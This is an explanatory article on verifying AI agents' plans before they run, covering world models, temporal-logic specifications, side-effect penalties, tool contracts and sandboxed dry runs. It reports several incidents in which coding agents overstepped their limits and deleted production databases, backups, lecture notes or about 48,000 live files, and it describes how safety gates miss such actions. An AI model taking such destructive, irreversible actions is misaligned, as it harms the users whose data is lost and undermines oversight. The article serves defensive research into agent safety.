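# Verifying AI plans and outputs before they are executed

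## What it means to check an action before it is taken

Verification before execution means examining what an AI system proposes to do, and the probable consequences, before it acts. It matters most for agents, the AI systems that choose and carry out actions such as running commands, calling other software or moving a robot's arm. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a reader can ignore, an agent's wrong command changes something as soon as it runs, and some changes can't be undone. Most of the methods are older than the agents and come from formal methods (the mathematical study of whether a program or machine behaves as it should), control theory and research on causal inference. Their use on agents built around large language models is recent, and the literature is still small. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work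 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents' plans, and ended up with 38 studies, the oldest from 2022.

### The disk-space case

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes on a nearly full disk. The agent lists the largest directories, finds one with 60 gigabytes of experimental results that nobody has opened for a year, and proposes to delete it. The directory may hold the only copy of the results, or there may be another on a backup server.

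The text of the delete command is the agent's output. An output can also be a program, a report or a message. Running the command is an action. A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that the agent proposes before carrying out any of them. For example, the agent might plan to compare the directory with the backup, delete the directory if the two match, and otherwise stop and ask the user.

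*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a research programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, divides the work of judging a plan among three components. A world model predicts what an action will do to its surroundings. A specification states precisely which outcomes, or which sequences of events, are acceptable. A checker, which the paper calls a "verifier", decides whether the plan meets the specification, given the model's predictions.

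In the disk-space case, the world model can be crude. A table of files and their locations would be enough, with a rule that deleting a directory removes every file under it from this disk and leaves the backup server unchanged. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the world model used by language-model agents as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. The function can be a language model or ordinary program code.

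The specification might require that a readable copy of every file still exist somewhere when the plan ends, unless the user has marked the file as disposable. It checks for the copy at the end of the plan because a backup helps only if it survives the action. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that an AI coding agent deleted both the production database and the backups of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The cloud provider later resolved the problem.

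Both outcomes of the disk-space case have happened. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition. The backup system had failed, and the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not the AI. A month later the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that he recovered them because the file-hosting service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. Both agents took the same kind of action, but whether the files could be recovered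 depended on the backups, which inspecting the action alone would not have revealed.

A checker's verdict can stop an action only if there is a gate, a point at which the checker can hold the action back before it takes effect. *AWAM-0* (2026) describes one in a robot system. One component proposes a movement, a second predicts the future that would result, and a reviewer assesses the prediction with fixed rules. If the reviewer approves, the robot carries out the first 28 actions; if not, the objection goes back to the proposing component, which plans again. Commands that involve only the built-in controller skip the review. That may be reasonable for routine movements, but a gate can't stop actions that bypass it, and users can choose to run an agent without one. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whose statement Willison (2026) reproduces, explained why the company's coding agent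 Codex had deleted some users' files. The model had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and then deleted the real one by mistake. This happened most commonly when users had given the agent full access, with neither automatic review nor a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch.

### The question, in words and in symbols

Let s be the present state of the computer, π = (a₁, …, aₙ) the plan and M the world model. If the agent starts from s and follows π, the model allows a certain set of courses of events, each running from the first state to the last. Write M(s, π) for that set, and φ for the set of courses that the specification accepts. The checker has to determine whether

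M(s, π) ⊆ φ,

or in words, whether every course of events that the model allows under this plan satisfies the specification. Dantas and colleagues write the question as π ⊨ φ, "the plan satisfies the property", where φ is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements on the order of events. Their definition speaks of the single trace that a plan produces. Speaking of all the courses that the model allows has the advantage of keeping the uncertainty in view.

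In the disk-space case, the uncertainty is about the present. The agent does not know whether the backup server holds the results, so the model has to cover both possibilities. The plan "delete the directory" satisfies the specification only if the backup exists, so it fails the check. A plan that first compares the directory with the backup, and deletes only if they match, satisfies the specification in both cases, provided that the comparison is reliable and nothing happens to the backup before the deletion. The checker can distinguish the two plans even though the agent's abilities are the same under both.

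Taken strictly, though, this test would block nearly everything, since a backup disk can always fail an hour later. The probabilistic form is more forgiving. It requires that the predicted probability of a violation stay below a chosen limit δ:

P(violation | s, π, M) < δ.

If the model puts the chance of a missing backup at 5 per cent, then deleting outright carries a 5 per cent chance of violation, and a limit of 0.1 per cent rules it out. Comparing the files with the backup first reduces the risk to the chance that the comparison errs or that the backup disappears before the deletion. But somebody has to supply the 5 per cent figure, and it may be little more than a guess. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues therefore lets a world model return a set of probability distributions rather than one. A cautious checker can then use the worst of them. If the chance of a missing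 backup lies anywhere between 1 and 20 per cent, it uses 20.

### What a positive answer is worth

In either form, "yes" means that every course of events the model allows satisfies φ, or M(s, π) ⊆ φ. This carries over to the actual computer only if the model allows every course of events that can really happen. If R is the set of those courses of events, the condition is R ⊆ M(s, π), which the checker does not establish.

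Even when the user's instructions are clear, a check can fail if the checker misunderstands what the action will affect. In September 2026, a coding agent was rebuilding a test environment on a Windows machine with explicit instructions, as Cross reports, to modify only a test copy. The environment contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. A checker that also mistook the junctions for ordinary folders would have approved the deletion.

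Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. If the model also includes events that could not happen, the checker will reject some harmless plans, but the plans it approves will still satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, this minimum is about 90 per cent after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred.

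The specification can also be at fault. Suppose the backup is complete and the agent deletes the directory, but a colleague's program reads the results from that directory every night. The plan meets the specification as written because a copy of every file survives, but the program breaks.

Some checkers have no world model and look only at the output, but they can still catch a good deal. Willison (2025) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a delete command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, which means the user's entire home directory. A rule forbidding `~/` in delete commands would have blocked it. No comparable rule would catch the junctions, because the text of a command does not show where a folder's contents are stored. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, while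 people often want to verify how outcomes relate to inputs.

### Before the plan, before the step, and afterwards

Dantas and colleagues classify 38 studies by when the checker works. In 15, it checks a plan before execution, in eight it works at runtime, and in six it works afterwards. The other nine have no definite time for the check.

Only a check of the whole plan before its first step can reject the plan before anything has changed. Suppose an agent plans to free disk space by shutting down a database, deleting a directory and restarting the database. A gate that examines one action at a time may well allow the shutdown and then block the deletion. No data is lost, but the database is down, the disk is still full, and someone has to fix both problems. A checker that had the full plan would have rejected it before the shutdown. However, this kind of check requires a full plan, and agents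 often choose the next command only after reading the result of the last one. Most of the fifteen studies require a finite workflow defined in advance.

Checking each action just before it runs suits agents that plan as they go. It also uses more current information. Suppose a plan to delete a directory is approved, and an hour later another program writes new results there. Only a check just before the deletion can take those results into account. Such a check may look a few steps ahead, but it cannot cover actions that the agent has not yet generated.

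Checking the record after a run provides the most evidence, because the check uses what happened rather than a prediction, but it cannot prevent anything in that run. It can still limit the damage where something outside the agent's reach allows a recovery, as in Baude's case, and it can expose an error in the world model before the next task.

Simulating a plan combines well with checking the predictions as the plan is carried out. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays a set of computer games using an executable model of each game. A helper program simulates a proposed sequence of moves in the model and makes the same moves in the real game. After each move, it compares the predicted screen with the observed one and stops at the first difference. The agent is instructed not to bypass the helper and access the game directly,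 but nothing else prevents it.

### Two kinds of error

A checker's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 20 would destroy the only copy of some data. The checker lets 2 of the 20 through and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, which gives a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Even at these rates, 49 of the 67 deletions it blocks are harmless, so a user who looks into the warnings will find nearly three in four of them groundless. Lowering the limit δ reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and only a better model or a better specification reduces both.

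A safety check can allow a harmful command and then block an attempt to stop it within minutes. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post whose details deserve some caution, describes an agent that was clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, in July 2026. Its command seemed to affect only cache directories, but the shell, the program that interprets commands, replaced a variable in it with nothing, which turned it into a command to delete everything. The safety layer let the command through. When the agent detected the loss and tried to stop the process, the same layer blocked it twice.

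### What the check takes for granted

All of this assumes that the goal is known. The user in the disk-space case asked for space and did not mention the results, perhaps because it never occurred to them that anyone would touch them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on unstated requirements like this one. A language model simulates the environment by checking whether each action is possible and working out its effects, but it does not reason about the user's intent and has no access to the criteria by which the agent passes or fails. Even a perfect model of the file system would predict only which files would be deleted, not whether anyone would object.

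Checking an action before it is taken also assumes that someone or something can predict its consequences. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what acting over several steps requires: identifying the current state, representing temporal and causal dependencies between events, testing whether an action's preconditions hold, and estimating the states that might follow. The number of steps a prediction covers matters as much as its accuracy. For example, if the "backup" of a file is really a synchronised folder, deleting the file will also delete the server's copy a minute later. A prediction that stops at the delete command would miss this second deletion and show one surviving copy.

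The model must also get cause and effect right. Li and colleagues call the role of a world model explicitly counterfactual, because it has to predict how things would change if the agent took the action. Learning what usually occurs together is not enough. Suppose a model learns from a company's logs, in which deleting directories named "old" almost never led to a loss. Those deletions were harmless because employees had looked inside the directories first, and the name had little to do with it. If an agent deletes directories by name without looking inside, a model that has learned only the pattern in the logs will still predict that nothing will be lost.

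## Stating what counts as an acceptable result

Before a checker can test a plan against φ, the set of acceptable courses of events, somebody has to describe that set. Nobody could list all its members, so people write rules that define it. Logicians worked out good notations for such rules decades ago. Writing rules that match what people want is harder, and most errors at this stage are failures to do so.

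### From a requirement to a rule

A rule can restrict the states that occur, the order of actions, the origin of data, or quantities. In the disk-space case, a state invariant would require every file to have a readable copy at every moment. This is stricter than requiring a copy only when the plan ends. A plan that deletes the results and reruns the experiment to regenerate them might pass a test of the end state, but it breaks the invariant until the rerun finishes, and if the rerun fails, the results are lost.

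An ordering rule would require the agent to compare the directory with the backup before deleting it. A data-flow rule would require the path in the delete command to come from the output of that comparison, so that the agent cannot compare one directory and delete another. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for an airline agent, whose refund amounts must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. A numerical limit would prevent the agent from deleting more than 60 gigabytes. Limits on a single call often go into a tool contract, which states what must be true before an agent calls a tool and what the tool guarantees afterwards.

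The checker needs the predicted state to apply an invariant, a log of earlier actions to apply an ordering rule, and a running sum to apply a limit on the total. Data-flow rules are hard to check with language-model agents. When a model reads the output of the comparison and then types a path into a command, the checker can verify that the two paths are equal, but not that the model copied one from the other.

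### Rules about time

The usual notation for rules about order is linear temporal logic. Because an agent's run ends, the version for finite traces fits best. A trace is a sequence of steps, and at each step certain basic statements, such as "the agent deletes the directory", are true or false. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, list four temporal operators. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds now or at some later step, and X p that it holds at the next step. p U q means that p holds until q does, and that q does come. With "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), that is enough for the disk-space case:

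G copy
At every step, every file has a readable copy.

(¬delete U match) ∨ G ¬delete
The agent does not delete the directory until the comparison has found a match, and if the comparison never finds one, the agent never deletes the directory.

G (stop → F start)
Whenever the agent stops the database, it starts it again later.

The comparison rule needs its second half, which is easy to leave out. The formula p U q is false if q never becomes true, so the shortened rule can be satisfied only if a match occurs. An agent that found a mismatch and sensibly left the directory alone would violate the shortened rule.

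The copy rule and the comparison rule are safety properties. They require that something bad never happens, and any violation shows after finitely many steps. Once the only copy is gone, nothing the agent does later can make the run acceptable. The database rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the database has been down, the agent might still restart it, so no finite beginning of a run can prove a violation. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved, in *Defining Liveness*, that every property of infinite runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. The user's request in the disk-space case combines the two, since an agent that does nothing meets the safety requirement to lose no data but not the liveness requirement to free space.

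A checker that has the complete, finite plan can determine whether the database restarts before the plan ends. A monitor that receives only the steps so far cannot determine this, so it can enforce fewer properties. Adding a deadline helps, because "restart the database within ten steps" is a safety property whose violation can be detected at the tenth step.

The end of a trace can also change what a formula means. Saha and colleagues give the example p ∧ G (p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)). Over infinite traces, it requires p to be true at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, because each step where p holds requires p to hold again two steps later. A checker that applied the formula to finite plans would therefore reject all of them.

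### A refund policy as a formula

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper from Amazon Web Services and three universities, translated the refund policy of the airline Ryanair into logic. According to one clause, a passenger "may be entitled for a refund" if the scheduled departure "is delayed by at least 5 hours". Suppose an agent issues refunds and a gate checks each one. The obvious translation is

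delay ≥ 5 → eligible.

The word "may" has already gone. The clause also leaves open whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. An and colleagues note that the policy states the condition of not having travelled explicitly in other cases. If it applies here too, the formula should be

(delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled) → eligible.

A passenger who flew six hours late gets a refund under the shorter formula but not under the longer one. Both formulas are consistent with the rest of the policy, so no logical test can settle which to use, and someone at the airline has to decide.

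Neither formula would stop a wrong refund, because each states only when a passenger is eligible, and the gate must detect when a passenger is not. It therefore also needs the rule G (refund → eligible) and a complete list of the grounds for eligibility. A translator who instead read the clause's "if" as "only if" would get G (refund → delay ≥ 5), and the gate would then refuse refunds to passengers whom the airline had denied boarding.

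Those passengers caused trouble in the real translation too. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The automatic translation missed the link and produced two separate rules:

(operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬eligible
denied_boarding → eligible

These rules contradict each other when someone is denied boarding on a flight that operated. The solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, reported the case as impossible and listed both rules. The fix is to add the exception to the rule against refunds. Contradictions are easier to catch than some other errors because a solver can find them.

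### How accurately models translate

Language models now do much of this translation. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, and their main evidence is two results from the benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The models had to turn English descriptions of puzzles (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, painting floor tiles) into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), as a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. Only 24.8 per cent of translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o had the right meaning when it was given no examples, and Google's Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2 per cent after fine-tuning.

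Zuo and colleagues checked each planning problem a model wrote against a reference version. They turned both into graphs, added every fact that the goal implies, and tested whether the graphs matched regardless of the objects' names. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but about 70 per cent of all the problems it wrote were solvable and still wrong. A checker that tested only for solvability would have passed them.

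Newer models do far better on the same puzzles. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt and without examples, GPT-4.1-mini got the meaning right in 18 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 93 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 97 per cent. Sixty problems are a small part of the original test set, but GPT-4.1-mini's poor score suggests they were not unusually easy. The 2024 range no longer reflects what models can do with short, orderly descriptions.

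On problems with durations and numerical quantities, 98 per cent of GPT-5.5's translations passed all the automatic checks, but only 7 per cent matched the reference exactly. A translation can differ from the reference and still mean the same thing, so the share that were correct probably lies between those two figures. One of the automatic checks used a language model to judge whether a translation was faithful. In an audit of 24 outputs, its judgements agreed with human ones 13 times, which is hardly better than chance.

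PDDL results are only indirectly relevant to safety, because these problem files specify a starting state and a goal but not what to avoid on the way. Studies of temporal logic are more directly relevant. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one incorrect translation, the formula required an output at the exact moment the system entered a mode, but the original requirement did not.

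Saha and colleagues improve on this by comparing several candidates. Two language models, each at two settings, write four formulas for the same sentence. A program then finds short traces that one formula accepts and the others reject. A language model judges whether the English allows each trace, which is easier than composing a whole formula, and the models that wrote the formulas revise them. The method got 96.4 and 100 per cent right on two benchmarks after the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences, and 87.8 and 75.8 per cent with those sentences left in. Many of the ambiguous sentences involved "first". For example, "first compare, then delete" could mean only that a comparison comes at some point before a deletion, which would allow an agent to delete, compare and delete again.

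Real rules are longer than benchmark sentences. The sections of the Virginia driving code that Saha and colleagues translated average 273 words, against nine for a sentence in one of the benchmarks. For each formula, people judged whether the law also forbids the shortest trace that the formula forbids. It did in 89 of 106 cases. A correct formula must pass this test, but one that passes may still permit things the law forbids. Length may not be the main difficulty, though. In a test on 1,475 formulas in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell with the complexity of the formula and the depth of its temporal nesting, and less consistently with the length of the English.

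Models also write formulas when they should decline because the available vocabulary cannot express the goal. A checker would then enforce a rule that nobody asked for. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals from employees of their company, including 45 that the vocabulary could not express. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 per cent of the 90 goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the inexpressible ones.

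An and colleagues use redundancy to deal with unreliable translation. Their service translates a policy once, then has three models separately translate each chatbot answer about the policy. It approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy. They report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, which means that wrong approvals made up 0.6 per cent of all decisions, but this figure leaves out false alarms. Calculated from the underlying counts, the miss rate is 1.8 per cent (10 of 558 unacceptable answers approved) and the false-alarm rate is 85 per cent (962 of 1,131 acceptable answers turned away). That may suit a chatbot that can revise its answer or hand over to an employee, but an agent that had to stop at five out of six acceptable actions would be of little use.

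Agreement can also be tested within a single chain of translations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Neither kind of agreement helps much when every translator misreads the English in the same way, which could well happen with a vague refund clause.

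### Side effects that nobody listed

Even a perfect translation includes only the rules somebody wrote down, and none of those rules covers the colleague's nightly program. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to address this with a general penalty for side effects, so that nobody has to list them. The agent loses more reward the further its actions move the world from a baseline state chosen for comparison. A checker could set a limit on the same measure and block any plan that exceeds it.

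Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from state x to state y. If x is the present state, b the baseline and N the number of possible states, the penalty is

d(x, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0),

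with the sum over all states y. It measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline. Deleting the only copy of the results puts every state that contains them out of reach, whereas moving them to another disk costs little, because the agent can move them back.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019 in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces states with goals. It takes a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still pursue it after taking action a in state s. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is

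Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ stands for doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses. An agent that gives itself an administrator's password while clearing the disk pays a penalty, since it can now do better at many goals.

Much depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent's effect is measured against | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The disk as it was when the task began | Rewards undoing other people's changes, such as files a colleague saved in the meantime |
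| Inaction from the start | The disk as it would be if the agent had never acted | Rewards cancelling a good result: after rescuing a directory from a nightly clean-up, the agent gains by deleting it |
| Stepwise inaction | The disk as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Gives no reason to clean up after earlier actions |

Both papers favour stepwise inaction, but it can also miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the files are all still there a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues address this by predicting what would happen with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing further, and comparing the two futures. This works only if the world model's predictions reach as far as midnight.

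Another objection is the amount of computation required, since nobody can sum over all the states of a file server. Supporters reply that a sample of goals may be enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, from 2020, Turner and two colleagues trained an agent that avoided many side effects in a fairly rich simulated world, using a single, randomly generated auxiliary goal. But their agent could practise in the simulation, which an agent on a company's live server can't do.

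Reversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for harmlessness. Renaming the results directory is easy to undo, but the colleague's program still fails that night. Weighting the states or choosing the auxiliary goals to reflect what people care about could address this, but somebody would then have to state what people care about. Sometimes the task itself is to make an irreversible change. When a user asks an agent to empty the recycle bin, the penalty treats those files like any other lost files, even though the user's agreement makes the deletion acceptable.

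### What the user authorised

As a formula, this requirement is short:

G (delete → authorised).

The hard part is deciding when "authorised" is true. File permissions don't settle this, because they record what an account can do, and users often run agents under their own accounts. The request to free 50 gigabytes permits some deletions without specifying which. If the results belong to a colleague, the user may not have the right to permit their deletion. A "safe to delete" note in the directory may come from the owner or from an attacker. Systems that approve a coding agent's commands have to make this decision at every step, and they get some of the decisions wrong.

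*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a stated goal as evidence about the true goal, reliable only in the situations that the person who stated it had in mind. If the user was thinking of caches and old downloads, the request is weak evidence about what to do with experimental results, so a cautious agent leaves them alone. This approach fits the case well, but it requires guessing what the user had in mind.

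The agent can also ask the user, but its question must not mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) that people regularly infer more from a true statement than it logically implies. Suppose the agent writes, "The backup server is running. May I delete the old results?" The statement may be true, but the user will probably conclude that the server holds a copy of the results. A "yes" on that basis authorises very little, even though the message would pass a logical check.

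### Where the rules should come from

Hand-written rules are the easiest to inspect. They stay the same however persuasive a conversation becomes, and a few, such as the ban on `~/` in delete commands, prevent a lot of damage. But experts have to spend time writing them and can't foresee every task.

Having a model draft the rules makes long documents manageable. An and colleagues' system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules, though that is still a lot to review. For the Ryanair policy, several person-hours of correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and cut wrong approvals from 2 of 18 to none, although about two-thirds of the test cases had been used in making the corrections. He and colleagues check for missing rules by going through the policy clause by clause. This is sensible because a reviewer who reads only the formulas will not notice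 what is missing. For reviewers who do not read temporal logic, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original text, and timelines that show what the formula requires.

Inferring the criteria from the conversation is the only approach that can account for what a particular user wants from a particular task. For example, the user may have said "careful, the thesis data is on there somewhere", which no policy document contains. But the inferred criteria are a guess, they may not include a rule that anyone can test in advance, and hostile text in the conversation can influence them.

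These strengths suggest writing a few absolute prohibitions by hand, using drafted and reviewed rules for company policy, and using inference for the particular task, provided that inference only adds restrictions to the other rules. If the conversation suggests that the user would mind a deletion, the gate should block it even where the written rules allow it. If the conversation suggests that the user wouldn't mind something the written rules forbid, the agent should still not go ahead, because an unnecessary question takes a minute and a wrong guess may destroy the files.

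## Building a model that predicts what an action will do

The rule G copy can block a deletion only if the world model M predicts that the deletion will remove the last copy. People can write M by hand, run the action in a copy of the real system, or train a network on records of past actions. These methods differ considerably in the resources they need, and even more in what they leave out.

### Rules written by hand

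The oldest kind of model lists, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. As *Contract2Tool* (2026) recounts, this form goes back to the planning system STRIPS, and PDDL later standardised it. In the disk-space case, deleting a directory d from a server s could look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?d ?s)
  :precondition (stored ?d ?s)
  :effect (not (stored ?d ?s)))
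```

A state is a list of facts, such as "the laptop stores the results" and "the backup server stores the results". The checker first looks for the precondition on the list. It then removes the facts that the effect negates and adds any that the effect asserts:

S′ = (S \ removed facts) ∪ added facts.

Deleting the results from the laptop leaves the fact about the backup server in place, so the plan passes.

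Whatever the effect does not mention stays as it was. This makes the prediction fast and repeatable, but it is also where most of the errors come from. If the backup is really a synchronised folder, the action above predicts a surviving copy, and the prediction is wrong. Someone who knows about the synchronisation can add a second effect:

```
(forall (?t) (when (synced ?d ?s ?t)
                   (not (stored ?d ?t))))
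```

In words, the copy on any server t that synchronises the directory with s disappears too.

Classical PDDL also treats every fact missing from the starting state as false. The checker therefore blocks a deletion when no backup is recorded, which is cautious. But the same rule is dangerous for a fact like "another program reads this directory", because if nobody has recorded the colleague's nightly program, the model treats it as nonexistent.

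Experts must spend time writing rules by hand for every action, but running the rules takes almost no compute. This approach suits systems with few, stable rules. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues recommend program code wherever the rules are fixed and someone can express them, because code gives the same answer every time and others can inspect it. Language models increasingly write that code, as they did for the agent that played computer games with an executable model of each game.

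### Contracts for tools

A tool contract applies the same idea to the software that an agent calls. *ToolGate* (2026) gives one for a tool that lists files. The precondition is that the current directory exists in a symbolic record of the file system. The postcondition is that the tool's answer matches the record for that directory. If both are true, the system stores the answer and moves to the next state. The system would therefore detect an outdated record when the tool's answer didn't match it. That is good enough for listing files, but with a delete command the mismatch would appear only after the deletion.

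In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a tool T is a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds when input i can take the tool from state s to state s′. Adding a precondition gives a restricted tool with the relation

Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′).

The restricted tool runs the same code but is available in fewer states. Because D is a relation, one input can have several possible outcomes, and a checker can require all of them to be acceptable. A contract for a delete tool could specify that the synchronised copy may or may not survive, which is more accurate than the single outcome in the PDDL action.

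Contracts suit tools with well-defined interfaces, such as databases and booking systems, but somebody has to supply them. *Contract2Tool* notes that earlier work usually assumed contracts were available, and tries to infer them from evidence of how the tools behave. This saves labour, but if no recorded deletion touched a synchronised folder, the inferred contract is unlikely to mention synchronisation.

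### Simulators and dry runs

A simulator is a program that carries out the transitions itself. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it can be based on physical equations, hand-made rules, recorded data or trained components. The choice matters when someone has to vouch for the result, because a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which its equations hold, whereas the reliability of a trained one depends on its data and how well it generalises. A digital twin is tied to one particular machine or process and kept synchronised with it, though it misses anything that has changed since the last update. Building and synchronising a twin may be worth the expense for a factory robot or a power plant, where a trial run could cause injury or damage.

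In software, an agent can often run the real command on a copy instead of simulating it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives an agent a branch of the file system that shares all files with the original until something writes to them. The agent runs its commands in the branch, and the system then either merges the changes or discards them. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, and merging a small change takes under a millisecond. *Sandlock* (2026) captures the file changes that a program makes, so the user can commit, discard or keep them. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves and restores running processes within milliseconds, by recording only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

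This is probably the best model available for the disk-space case. The checker deletes the directory in the branch, lists the files that have disappeared and applies the specification to that list. Nobody needs to have thought of junctions in advance. If the branch had included the live folders, a dry run of the rebuild on the Windows machine would have shown about 48,000 files missing before any real files were deleted.

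A dry run predicts well only the effects that occur inside the copy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that work in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files and restricted network access. If the plan includes an e-mail or a payment, the sandbox can block it, but the rest of the run may then differ from what would really happen. If the sandbox lets it through, the action has real effects and the run is no longer a dry run. A dry run can also miss effects that happen later. The colleague's program won't run in the branch at midnight, and a synchronisation service that acts a minute later may not be part of the copy.

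### Models trained on recorded transitions

When nobody can write down the rules of an environment or make a copy of it, a neural network can learn to predict what an action will do from records of what happened before. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor then takes this state and an action and returns the next state. Feeding each predicted state back into the predictor with the next action gives a prediction over many steps.

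The compression makes prediction fast, but it can discard details that matter. Wang and colleagues review the main designs with this risk in mind. A latent state may blur or omit a hazard, and people find it hard to check whether it has. Models that learn only what helps with a task, like DeepMind's MuZero, may omit facts that matter for safety but not for the score. Models that generate video can look realistic while getting the physics wrong. Trained models suit robots and vehicles, where recordings are plentiful and friction or contact is hard to put into equations, but they are poorly suited to rare accidents because there are few recordings of them.

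### Language models as predictors

A language model can predict the next state without training on the system in question. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, asked GPT-4o to describe in a few words how a web page would change after each candidate click. They used a second prompt to score the descriptions, and the agent took the action with the best score. This raised the success rate on one set of test websites from 17.6 to 23.6 per cent. An agent that explored the sites by actually clicking, and reset them afterwards, reached 26.2 per cent, but it took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with three to four for the agent that used predictions. Such exploration is hardly possible on live websites, because an order or a message cannot be undone.

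The method did best when it predicted one step ahead. Its advantage shrank at two and three steps, mainly because the model began to simulate clicks on elements that were not on the page it had predicted.

Models predict the results of actions better when they are trained to do so. The Qwen team trained the models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how terminals, search engines, websites, phones and other software respond. The team tested them on 2,170 steps from runs by strong agents, taken from different sources than the training data. A language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it out of 100. The larger Qwen model averaged 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score on search results, which change as the web changes, was 37.8.

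The scoring rules required the output of a calculation to match exactly, but accepted a plausible answer for things that were on the computer before the run began, such as installed software or existing files. That is fair, because no model can guess the contents of a disk it has never read. But it leaves a gap that matters for safety, since whether the backup server holds the results is one of these facts. The team also found that the simulation got worse without a detailed description of the starting state.

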